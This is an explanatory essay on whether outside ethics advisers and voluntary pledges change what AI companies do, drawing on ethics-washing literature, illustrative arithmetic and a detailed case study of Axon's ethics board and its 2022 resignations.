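# Do outside ethics advisers and signed pledges change what AI companies do?

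## What counts as outside ethics advice or a pledge, and how could we tell whether it worked?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide which systems to build, who may buy them and when they are safe enough to release. Since the late 2010s, several have brought outsiders into those decisions, or said they were doing so. Although no law required it, they have appointed councils of academics, clinicians, civil-liberties lawyers and people with careers in policing, and have signed public promises about safety testing, weapons and elections.

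Observers disagree about whether outside advice and pledges amount to legitimacy laundering or genuine influence. Legitimacy laundering, which critics often call ethics washing, means using respected outsiders or public promises to gain trust without changing decisions. Genuine influence means a change in a decision that would not have happened without the adviser or the pledge. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because a company that listens and one that doesn't can issue much the same announcement. A company may also do both, taking advice on one product and using the same advisers only to gain trust for the next.

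### What outside bodies can do

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as a collective body "intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which includes committees of employees. The term "advisory board" is narrower. It means a group of outsiders whom a company chooses to give it advice that it may ignore, so it excludes regulators and the company's own ethics staff. Schuett and colleagues expect employees to get information more easily than outsiders, but outsiders to disagree more freely.

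Outside bodies differ most in the powers the company grants them. The weakest can only comment when asked. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced a council of researchers and clinicians who would advise it and pose questions. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The announcement gives the council no right to see a product before launch.

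A stronger arrangement gives advisers a right to be consulted. Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, promised to discuss ethically risky products with its AI ethics board before launching them. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board existed to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Such a right depends on the company being willing to honour it. Nine members resigned three years later. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that had staffed the board, they wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

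A body that is free to publish can make its advice harder to ignore. Schuett and colleagues say that members can make their view public and provoke an outcry, or resign, while employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can press the directors. These forms of pressure don't require legal power, but they depend on an audience that cares.

Some outside bodies can block a company's decisions, but only if they are legally separate from the company and have a contract with it. Even then, the company can refuse to comply and accept liability for the breach, and the contract may let its directors override the body. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, they knew of one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. It can overturn decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, but not decisions about product launches.

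The last power is to appoint directors, who oversee the company's management. Schuett and colleagues raised it only as an idea for further research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put it into practice with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as five people with no financial stake in the company and the authority to select a growing share of its board. A trust of this kind chooses directors but can't ensure that they decide well. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four of seven seats as the Trust's in October 2026, one of them vacant, and noted that the trust agreement is not public. Later that month the company filed to sell shares to the public. Under the proposed structure, the Trust would still elect most directors, while the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals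 who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

A body that can block decisions or appoint directors is not strictly an advisory board, because the company cannot simply ignore it. Boards also don't necessarily gain powers in order. For example, a board may be free to publish but have no right to be told about anything in advance.

### What makes a pledge more than words

A voluntary pledge is a public promise about future conduct that no law required when the company or person made it. Governments often ask for these pledges, as the White House did with AI companies in 2023. Harrison notes in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that agreements between industry and government often come with an explicit or implied threat of regulation, so companies can be under considerable pressure to sign a "voluntary" pledge. AI companies have also made promises in their own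 frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. A framework may include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate.

Pledges vary in how specific they are, who can check them and what happens when a company breaks them. A promise to offer cash rewards to people who report security flaws is specific enough for anyone to check by looking for the reward scheme, whereas a promise to "advance privacy" is hard to break because almost any activity would satisfy it. Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of the text of the 2023 commitments was vague in this way, with no monitoring mechanism or penalties.

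Checking is often the weakest part of a pledge, and this was true long before AI. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. Firms that report voluntarily have reason to make themselves look good. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) therefore assessed one American pollution programme using figures that factories had to disclose by law, because voluntary reports might be greenwash. Audits can also check the wrong thing. In the Canadian chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, Harrison writes, auditors checked whether a plant had the required management system but did not check its emissions.

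A company that breaks a pledge can face a contractual penalty, a new law, lost customers or embarrassment. The consequences depend heavily on how the pledge is worded and checked, because people can't punish a breach they can't identify.

### From advice to a changed product

Suppose a company is planning a product that its advisory board would object to. For the objection to matter, the board must hear of the plan in time and give its advice, someone with authority must listen, and the decision must change and stay changed.

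A company can consult outside advisers too late for them to change a product. Axon's ethics board thought it essential to be involved from the earliest stage, because later design changes become too expensive, but it once learned of a product only shortly before the meeting where it had to discuss it. Outside advisers also rely mostly on the company for information. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might, intentionally or not, withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents.

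The board must then say something useful. Axon's board held two full meetings a year, and company presentations took up much of the early ones. Procedural rules matter more than they seem to. If a decision needs too many members present, the board will tend to do nothing, and if only the company can call an urgent meeting, the board may not meet in an emergency.

The best evidence on what happens next comes from inside companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at US technology companies. One recalled being told, about a major product due to ship in three months, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix might delay a launch or compete with another feature. Many admitted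 that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Keeping a formal policy or body apart from the work it should govern is called decoupling. Outside advisers probably face the same obstacles in a worse form, since a part-time outsider is likely to have less access than these employees did, but they can resign in public without losing their main job.

A changed decision may not last. Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics teams whose influence depended on the backing of particular executives, and several interviewees lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. A company can also remove a safeguard in a later version of the product that the advisers never see.

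### The counterfactual

A pledge or an adviser had an effect if the company acted differently from how it would have acted without them. Nobody can directly observe what the company would have done, which is called the counterfactual. Comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not is unreliable because companies choose whether to sign. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih note in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to take part may not be random and may be correlated with the outcomes. A difference between signatories and other companies that existed before signing, and so did not result from it, is called a selection effect.

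An invented example shows the size of the mistake. Independent assessors score the safety practices of two groups of AI companies out of 100, once just before one group signs a pledge and again a year later.

| Invented average scores | Before signing | One year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Non-signatories | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Gap | 20 | 25 | +5 |

A supporter of the pledge could point to the 25-point gap after signing. But 20 of those points were there beforehand. The supporter could point instead to the 10 points that signatories gained, but companies that signed nothing gained 5 in the same year, perhaps because customers had become more demanding. The subtraction that isolates the effect removes both the old gap and the common trend:

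(70 − 60) − (45 − 40) = 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Put another way, the estimated counterfactual for the signatories is 60 + 5 = 65, and they reached 70. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

This estimate holds only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge. If the signatories had already planned improvements worth 9 points and signed because the promise was easy to keep, the true effect is 1 point. The estimate would be too low if 2 of the non-signatories' 5 points came from copying what the signatories had promised, because the common trend would then be 3 points and the effect on signatories 7. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the usual statistical models may adjust away the mechanisms through which a programme works. For instance, an analyst who compared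 only companies with equally large safety teams would miss the effect of a pledge that worked by making companies hire safety staff.

A programme's apparent effect can shrink once we account for changes that would have happened anyway. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to half the 1988 level by 1995. Releases fell by 55%, and many people credited the programme with all of it. Harrison excluded the reductions made before the programme began and allowed for those that non-participants also made, which left a reduction of less than 11%. Even that figure may partly reflect which firms chose to join.

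The data needed for the subtraction often do not exist. The EPA gathered no data on trends among firms outside Performance Track, another of its programmes, so it could never show that members made improvements they would not have made anyway, as Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. Wang and colleagues likewise scored only signatories of the White House AI commitments. They found that the earliest signatories scored higher than later ones, and they suspect that those companies' business practices fitted the promises better, which would be a selection effect. A comparison group would be hard to assemble, since most of the largest American developers signed.

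### Four questions for a claimed success

Studying an advisory board usually means studying one company and one decision, so we can't compare average outcomes with and without advice. We have to infer what the company would have done without the board from dates, documents and the accounts of people who were there. Four questions help assess any claimed success: did the change follow the advice, did the company give anything up for it, do other causes explain it, and did it last?

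The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If managers dropped a product before the board discussed it, the board deserves no credit. But if the advice came first, that proves little by itself, because a company can ask for advice it already intends to take.

A change that costs the company money is stronger evidence that outside advice worked. A company has little reason to refuse a free improvement and might well have made it anyway, whereas giving up a contract or delaying a launch calls for an explanation. OpenAI reported that experts' feedback had shaped the tone of the messages it sends to parents when a teenager may be in distress. That is easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of what the council could do about a profitable product, because rewording a message costs almost nothing. An inexpensive change can still be a sign of influence if the adviser noticed something that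 everyone inside the company had missed.

A company may also change because of new laws, bad press, demanding customers or staff protests. Asking the company may not settle which cause mattered because, as Harrison observes, a firm that hopes to avoid regulation has an interest in persuading officials that it would behave well without any. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed persuaded product teams mainly by presenting ethics as regulatory compliance or product quality. Companies therefore tend to take advice that they had some other reason to follow, and the adviser deserves only part of the credit for the change.

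Nobody can know on the day a change is announced whether it will last, and there is no natural cut-off for deciding that it has. A sensible test is whether the change survived the first serious pressure to undo it, such as a rival's launch or a new chief executive. Even a safeguard that the company removed after four years protected people during that time.

### Why failures are easier to see

The public sees an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. Under a limited confidentiality agreement, members of Axon's board could discuss a product once the company had made it public, but not anything that never reached production. They were therefore least free to describe any success in talking Axon out of a product altogether. Ahlawat and colleagues note that even when a changed product goes on sale, the harms averted by the change are difficult to evaluate.

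Failure, by contrast, leaves a public record. Members resign and publish their reasons, journalists report the dispute, and anyone can examine the product the members objected to. Companies bias the record toward success by advertising small changes that make them look attentive, and advisers may be inclined to believe their time was well spent. The missing cases are mostly the unpublicized ones in between, such as a plan that somebody dropped after an awkward meeting.

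A shortage of documented successes is therefore weaker evidence against advisory boards than it looks, though it isn't evidence in their favour. Someone who claims a hidden success should be able to offer evidence that others can check, such as a dated memo, an account from a former member, or a product that competitors sold and the company did not.

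## Why might a company seat critics on a board or sign a promise?

A company takes a risk when it appoints its critics. They may object to profitable products, and if they resign, they attract more attention than if they had never joined. A public promise is also risky, because journalists can quote it if the company breaks it. On the laundering account, companies take these risks because critics and promises bring them trust while requiring little change to their plans. On the influence account, somebody in the company wants better decisions, or at least fewer expensive mistakes, and expects outsiders to help.

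### Legitimacy laundering

The theory behind the laundering account predates the AI industry. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and firms have so many departments and policies that seem to have little to do with their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt whatever society regards as proper because doing so brings support and protects them from criticism, whether or not the new department achieves anything. A firm puts up No Smoking signs partly so that nobody can accuse it of negligence. Managers commission economic forecasts that "no one may read, understand, or believe" because the forecasts reassure investors and, if the plan fails, help show that the managers acted prudently. An ethics board could likewise reassure outsiders and help a company defend itself if something goes wrong.

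The structure an organisation is expected to have often gets in the way of its work, and Meyer and Rowan thought organisations cope by keeping the two separate, which they called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ritual. Hospitals, they wrote, "treat, not cure, patients". An AI company would be doing something equivalent if it counted its meetings with advisers but didn't record which decisions they changed.

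Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. An education is much harder for a buyer to inspect than a car, and the ethics of an AI system probably are too. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. Wang and colleagues' findings fit this. They scored companies that had all accepted the White House commitments, and the scores ranged from 13% to 83%, although some of the promises suited some companies' businesses better than others.

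A company can gain trust it hasn't earned even if everyone who set up the board meant well. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that such structures produce as "in no way fraudulent", and took no position on whether decoupled organisations are good or bad for society overall.

Writers on AI have suggested several reasons, the simplest being that a company might want to borrow an adviser's reputation. Meyer and Rowan had already listed endorsements by important people among the outside measures of worth that organisations use. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies buy from university ethics labs. An adviser's name can be useful even to an organisation that doesn't want the advice. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, tells a story, based on a real case, of a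 law scholar who refused to be the ethics adviser to a research project on surveillance and explained her objections. Months later she learned that the project had won its grant with her name listed as ethics adviser. A company would have the same reason to want her name as this research project did.

A more serious charge is that talk about ethics delays law. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that ethics had become the easy option for governments unable or unwilling to regulate, and the new form of industry self-regulation. He recalled a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also objected to the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines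 for AI on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it was not enough to enforce the rights that already existed. People can go to court over a violation of their rights but not over a breach of an ethics guideline.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped to write those guidelines, and his account did much to spread the term "ethics washing". He sat on the Commission's expert group of 52 people. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations and four experts in ethics. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated facial identification, among others. By Metzinger's account,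 industry representatives then pressed to remove the phrase, and the published text instead referred to "tensions" that developers should weigh. Metzinger defined ethics washing as engaging in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. In an op-ed, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019), he called such debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

The episode is good evidence that a committee with many industry members can weaken a text, but weaker evidence that the guidelines delayed legislation. The group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late, and the European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024. Nobody knows whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines. Industry was not responsible for all the cuts. Klöver and Fanta report that an ethicist and a philosopher threatened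 to leave the group unless it removed a section on long-term risks, and the section was reduced to a footnote. Metzinger himself called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. The group advised a government, so it is at most an analogy for a board that a company picks for itself.

A company can also benefit from appointing critics because of confidentiality. A critic who joins the board usually learns more than she would outside it but is less free to publish what she learns. Members of Axon's board, for example, were less free to talk about products that never reached the public. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. But companies also have an innocent reason for these agreements,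 because few would show an unreleased product to people who were free to describe it to a competitor.

Later work on ethics washing has broadened the charge but not always made it more precise. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) reviews the literature and describes the practice as misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI when there is no substantive ethical argument and no ethicists are involved. A company that appointed distinguished ethicists and ignored them all might not fit that description, although it would be a clear case of legitimacy laundering.

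*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words on OpenAI's website. Of 424 articles, 16 used the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those used it only once. One of the articles that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title contained the word. Variants of "safe" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The result doesn't fit well with ethics washing, which the paper discusses in connection with it, because a company that wanted to gain trust with the word "ethics" would presumably use it more often. If OpenAI gained trust through its vocabulary, it did so with "safety", though counting words doesn't show whether the company's conduct matched.

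### Genuine influence

According to the influence account, companies consult outsiders to learn things they need to know but don't. Engineers may have little idea how police officers or unhappy teenagers will use a product, and people who have spent a year building it have reasons not to look for faults. Critics are more useful than friends because they are more likely to mention what the company would prefer not to hear. Even a company that cares only about avoiding lawsuits and failed launches could want such advice.

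Outsiders may also strengthen people inside the company who already agree with them. An employee who objects to a launch may be outnumbered, and perhaps has a reputation for slowing things down. Her manager has more to worry about if the company's own advisers also object and might resign. But a board could also weaken internal critics. Meyer and Rowan noted that dissidents gain strength when their organisation lacks the structures people expect of it, which suggests that adding those structures may have the reverse effect. Managers could, for example, put off worried staff by telling them the board is looking into the problem. Much probably depends on whether advisers speak to staff directly or hear only from the executives who appointed them.

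A written promise gives people a text to hold the company to. Lisa Koep interviewed professionals in corporate social responsibility, the part of a business that deals with its effects on society, in Britain, Ireland and the United States. According to a summary by Emerald Publishing, she found that public statements prompted action inside companies and made them accountable to people outside. One executive called such statements a "commitment device", something that makes it harder to go back on one's own intentions. The interviewees knew their companies well, but people whose jobs involve such statements are likely to think they do some good.

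*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between what a company says and what it does can be useful, though people usually treat it as hypocrisy. The paper regards talk as a kind of action because it helps to shape what people in an organisation expect of it and of themselves. Announcing an ideal can therefore start a change, even if the company never fully lives up to it. If companies could claim only what they had already achieved, they could not announce an ambition. The paper does not estimate how often such talk changes what companies do.

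Talk about ideals can also lose its effect over time. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk (2020)* describes managers whose lofty statements at first attract attention and scrutiny from their own employees. If the managers keep persuading themselves with the same statements, tensions build and employees disengage. On this view, conduct improves only when the talk allows for disagreement. This work is also conceptual, and there is much more theory about how promises might change companies than measurement of whether they do.

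Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns its critics against "ethics bashing", which means reducing ethics to ethics boards and self-regulation schemes and then dismissing it along with them. She traces this error to three misunderstandings: that ethics is merely a communications strategy, that it is an alternative to political representation and organising, and that moral philosophy is a detached academic pursuit with little to offer on practical problems. She sees ethics as a mode of inquiry that people can use to compare policies and to ask, for instance, whether a company should govern itself at all.

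Her argument shows that ethicists' advice isn't worthless just because companies misuse ethicists, but it doesn't show that any particular board works. van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees that people should not confuse ethics with a company's use of it, but suspects that flaws in how people practise ethics make it easier to misuse. He blames lists of general principles, and cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on the behaviour of software engineers. He prefers to start from particular problems. In the 1970s, the members of an American commission on medical and behavioural research could usually agree about specific cases, but disagreed about the principles behind them. If the same holds for AI, a board will be more useful discussing one product than drafting a code.

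It also matters which problems a company gives its advisers. Green (2021) argues that the real dispute in technology ethics is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it, since hardly anyone is against being ethical. Suppose a company asks its advisers how to make a face-recognition system equally accurate for all groups, but never asks whether it should sell the system to the police. The advisers might do excellent work on accuracy without affecting the decision to sell, which mattered most.

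### A promise as a bet on reputation

A company that makes a public promise stakes some of its reputation on keeping it. Suppose, to begin with, that the company cares only about money. Let B be the extra profit it would make by breaking the promise, p the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and L the loss it would suffer if they did. The company gains, on average, by breaking the promise when

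B > p × L.

Suppose a company has promised to let independent experts test every new model before release. Testing the next model would delay it by two months, and skipping the tests would bring in an extra $40 million. There is a 25% chance that someone finds out, in which case the company would lose $100 million through cancelled contracts and departing staff. The expected loss is 0.25 × $100 million = $25 million, so the company would gain $15 million on average by breaking its promise. Keeping the promise would be more profitable if the chance of detection were above 40%, or if the loss were above $160 million.

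A company profits more from breaking a promise when a rival is about to launch, when the product is valuable or when the promised safeguard turns out to be slow. That profit can change a great deal after signing, and the company may have made the promise when it had almost nothing to gain from breaking it.

Exact wording and independent checks make it more likely that a broken promise will be detected. Advisers can help too, if they see the relevant decisions and are free to talk about them.

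The loss, L, is larger if customers can easily switch, if staff who are hard to replace would leave, or if legislators are ready to act. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy (2026)*, drawing on research into false environmental claims, suggests that inflated claims may bring temporary legitimacy but erode trust when exposed. *AI-washing (2025)* adds that deception about AI can erode trust in the whole industry as well as in the brand. Both works are about companies that misdescribe their use of AI, so they apply to broken safety promises only by analogy. But if a broken promise also damages the rest of the industry, the company that broke it bears only part of the harm, and L is smaller than the total. A board can reduce L further, because a company caught doing something unpopular can reply that it consulted experts.

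The same arithmetic helps explain who signs. Suppose signing alone is worth $30 million to the invented company, because customers trust the company more or legislators drop a bill.

| Chance of detection | Sign and keep | Sign and break | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 25 = +5 | Sign and break |
| 50% | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 | Don't sign |

The company signs and breaks its promise if checks are weak, but doesn't sign if they are stronger. A second company, for which signing is worth $45 million, would sign under the stronger checks and keep its word, because it would still come out $5 million ahead (45 − 40 = 5). Better checking can therefore shorten the list of signatories while making each signature more informative, and a very long list may mean that the pledge requires little. This assumes that checks don't change the value of signing. People might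 well trust a checkable promise more, which would make signing more valuable and lead some companies to sign after all.

The inequality leaves out a lot. Some managers keep promises because they think they should, even when the inequality favors breaking them. Others break promises that were worth keeping, because the profit comes this quarter and a successor will bear the loss. Companies also have to guess both p and L, and may guess badly. And a company can often rewrite a promise instead of keeping or breaking it.

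### What each account predicts

The two accounts agree more than their supporters tend to admit. Both predict that companies will create new boards after a scandal, when a company that wants cover needs it most and employees who have been asking for outside advice are most likely to get it. The table marks such shared predictions, which cannot help us choose between the accounts.

| | If the body launders legitimacy | If the body has genuine influence | Does this help us decide? |
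|---|---|---|---|
| When the company creates it | After a scandal, or while legislators are considering rules | After a scandal, or before a difficult product decision | **Shared:** creation after a scandal. Creation without outside pressure favours influence |
| What it may see | General principles and nearly finished products | Plans and test results, early enough to change a design | Yes, but **shared:** a confidentiality agreement |
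| What happens when advice conflicts with revenue | The company overrules the advice or avoids asking for it | The company gives up money in at least some cases | Yes, more than anything else. **Shared:** the company accepts cheap advice |
| What the company publishes | Members' names and statements of principle | The advice, and reasons for accepting or rejecting it | Partly. **Shared:** publicity when the board starts work. Influential advisers may also prefer to work in private |
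| How long changes last | Until public attention moves on | Through a rival's launch or a change of chief executive | Partly. A real change can also end when a supporter inside the company leaves |

Conflict with revenue is the most useful test, but one costly concession isn't conclusive. The company might be giving up $10 million to protect a reputation worth $100 million, which is what a selfish company would do under the inequality. The adviser or pledge would still have had influence if it changed the decision, whatever the company's motive.

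Wagner offers a checklist that people can apply before any conflict arises. He wants companies and governments to involve affected groups early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, and be open about why they made their decisions. They should also choose standards they can justify and keep to them, make sure that ethics does not replace legal rights, and say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. A company that fails most of these tests deserves suspicion, but passing them is less informative because, as Meyer and Rowan argued, an organisation can turn oversight into a ceremony, and the outsiders meant to inspect it often accept its credentials at face value.

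### How one arrangement can do both

Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. Uses likely vary within firms too. The communications department may want a board for the names on the announcement, while the safety team wants somebody to back it up in meetings, and the same board can serve both purposes. Meyer and Rowan observed that employees who support an organisation's ceremonial front also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", so the ceremony and the useful work may depend on each other.

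The role of a board or a promise can also change over time. A promise made for show may start to constrain the company once critics have quoted it often enough. A board set up by an executive who believed in it may have nothing to do after that executive leaves.

The hardest cases are those in which a board's real influence makes the laundering more effective. For example, a board might persuade a camera company to delete footage of bystanders after a week. If the company cites the change as evidence that it can govern itself, legislators may abandon a bill that would have imposed the same rule on every manufacturer. The board's members could truthfully say that they had made the camera better, but the public might still be worse off, because the law would also have protected people filmed by competitors' cameras.

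## What did Axon's ethics board change, and did the changes last?

Axon's AI ethics board has probably left the fullest public record of any such body. The board published three reports, and most of its members wrote a fourth after resigning. Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, gave his side in interviews and posts. The record is mostly about two products, facial recognition on police body cameras and a drone armed with a Taser.

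### The board's terms

The board first met in April 2018 with eight members (Fortune, 2018). Smith said at the time that Axon was not developing facial recognition but had it "under active consideration", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Axon had a commercial reason to be interested. Cameras were getting cheaper, and MPR News (2018) reported that real-time facial recognition could help the company sell software subscriptions to police forces.

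A coalition of 42 civil-rights, technology and privacy groups told the new board in a letter that real-time face recognition on body cameras was "categorically unethical to deploy", regardless of safeguards. Axon had invited people from civil-liberties and racial-justice groups to join the board, but most declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

At its first meeting, the board set six operating principles, worded as promises from Axon. In one, Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board. The other five were mostly promises to tell members how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on, what inputs they used, how it protected people's data and how outsiders could oversee police use of its tools. None of the six required Axon to follow the board's advice or to give reasons for rejecting it. In 2019 the board called the company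 "fastidious" about keeping these promises and said Axon had answered every request for information.

Axon paid each board member a $5,000 annual fee and $5,000 for each of two full meetings, for a total of up to $15,000 a year. Some members declined the meeting fees or gave them to charity. One member served as an ombudsperson to whom employees could bring concerns, so the board could hear from staff without going through executives.

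### The 2019 decision on facial recognition

Members spent more time on facial recognition than on any other product. They examined three uses they thought less controversial than most: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three proved more difficult than members expected. For instance, they liked the idea of sparing a driver a trip to the police station, but they didn't know how often such trips happened. They also doubted that asking for the driver's consent would be enough, because people often feel unable to refuse the police.

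In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology performed poorly in real conditions, and worse for people of color, women and the young. Members would reconsider only if it became far more accurate and equally accurate for all groups. They also wanted evidence of a benefit, and an open, democratic decision before any jurisdiction adopted it. They asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products, either for cameras or for its online evidence store.

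In a reply quoted by Complex, Smith said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". He promised less than the board had asked for. His statement did not cover research or the evidence store, and "at this time" left Axon free to return to the idea later. Axon also accepted other recommendations, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

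Judged by the four questions for a claimed success, this was a modest one. Axon announced its decision after receiving the board's advice, but it had been holding off on building the product since well before then. In August 2018, when the board had met only once, Smith told investors that Axon had no date for launching facial recognition and no team "actively developing it", The Register (2018) reported. The board's report confirms that nobody at Axon was building face matching into a product in 2019. The board probably helped turn an open-ended delay into a public refusal, with reasons that people could quote later, but it didn't cancel a launch.

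Axon gave up little at first by refusing. Camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift, and Smith had warned investors of "technical failures with disastrous outcomes" if the company moved too early, according to Gizmodo's *Axon CEO Says Face Recognition Isn't Accurate Enough for Body Cams Yet*. Axon presumably gave up more as the technology improved. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor on the board, had expected improvement to take a while, which he told the New York Times "could be years," according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

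Axon had other reasons to hold back, including pressure from the civil-rights coalition. The best comparison is Motorola Solutions, its closest competitor in body cameras. Motorola told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could add facial recognition to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, according to the agency's story in the Sentinel Colorado. Motorola abstained without advice from Axon's board, so Axon might have abstained without that advice too. But Axon was the market leader, and Motorola may have found it easier to abstain because Axon had already refused in public.

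### The other changes members claimed

In a statement published by the Policing Project, the nine members who resigned in 2022 gave another example of their influence, Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool for collecting data from social media sites. This might be the board's best success, because withdrawing a finished tool usually costs a company more than declining to make one. But the members gave no name or date for the tool and didn't describe Axon's reasons, so outsiders can't check how much the board influenced the decision.

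The members also credited the board with getting Axon to promote legislation on licence-plate readers, the camera systems that record passing cars. Axon had announced that it would start making these readers, and the board responded with 15 recommendations. The ALI Adviser reports that the board feared Axon's entry would make cheap readers more common while many jurisdictions barely regulated them. Supporting a law is a smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a product, but a law would also bind Axon's competitors, which no promise from Axon could do. The members named no bill and didn't claim that one had passed.

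Other changes were inexpensive. At the board's suggestion, Axon trained employees to recognise unconscious bias. Members also kept insisting that Axon's real customer was the community being policed, and they say this led the company to set up a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders. After the resignations, Axon replaced both the coalition and the ethics board, according to the Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder.

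### A year of work on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. Members studied the plan, called ION, for more than a year. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) sets out the arguments on both sides. Friedman and colleagues were free to publish them because Axon had already announced the product.

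The board designed a small pilot limited to the use it found most persuasive, which was sending a drone with a Taser to confront an armed person. A Taser works only within 25 feet, so officers in that situation often use a gun. A drone could bring the Taser close enough without endangering an officer, and might save some of the more than 1,000 people American police shoot and kill each year. In the pilot, a human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved. Local legislators would have to authorise the drone, and Axon could disable it if a police force misused it.

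The board then voted 8–4 against this pilot, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. The four in favour thought the chance to reduce police killings justified a trial in a few cities. The majority took that benefit seriously but did not trust the safeguards to hold. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. In an average year, police forces in Florida alone employed nearly 1,100 officers who had previously been fired by an agency. It was also unclear whether more Tasers would mean fewer shootings. A study of Chicago police found that officers' use of force rose by 10% after they received Tasers and their use of firearms did not fall, although use of force declined again after Axon changed its training materials.

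Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would be kept in school ceilings, and their remote operator would use cameras installed around the building to find the attacker. Board members had once discussed schools briefly but never evaluated the idea or proposed safeguards for it. They thought it was dangerous, and also impractical because mass shooters often wear body armour and drones can't open doors, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

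### The resignations and the pause

Members and Smith describe the announcement differently. Members say Axon told them about it shortly before making it public, that they pleaded with the company to wait, and that it broke its promise to consult them. Friedman pointed out that Axon would not have a working product for a couple of years. "What's the emergency?" he asked in an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith said he had wanted to "initiate a conversation" and was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He regretted that some members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions.

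Smith's words on 2 June fit both accounts. He called for a "robust public discussion", but he also wrote, "We are officially beginning development", which is hard to reconcile with only starting a conversation. Axon could argue that it had technically kept its promise, because it had discussed a Taser drone with the board for a year and was not yet launching anything. But the operating principle also covered products that Axon was only considering, and the board had not had a proper chance to discuss this one for schools. Questions were still unanswered when Axon went public, but Axon chose the date and did not wait for the board to explain its vote.

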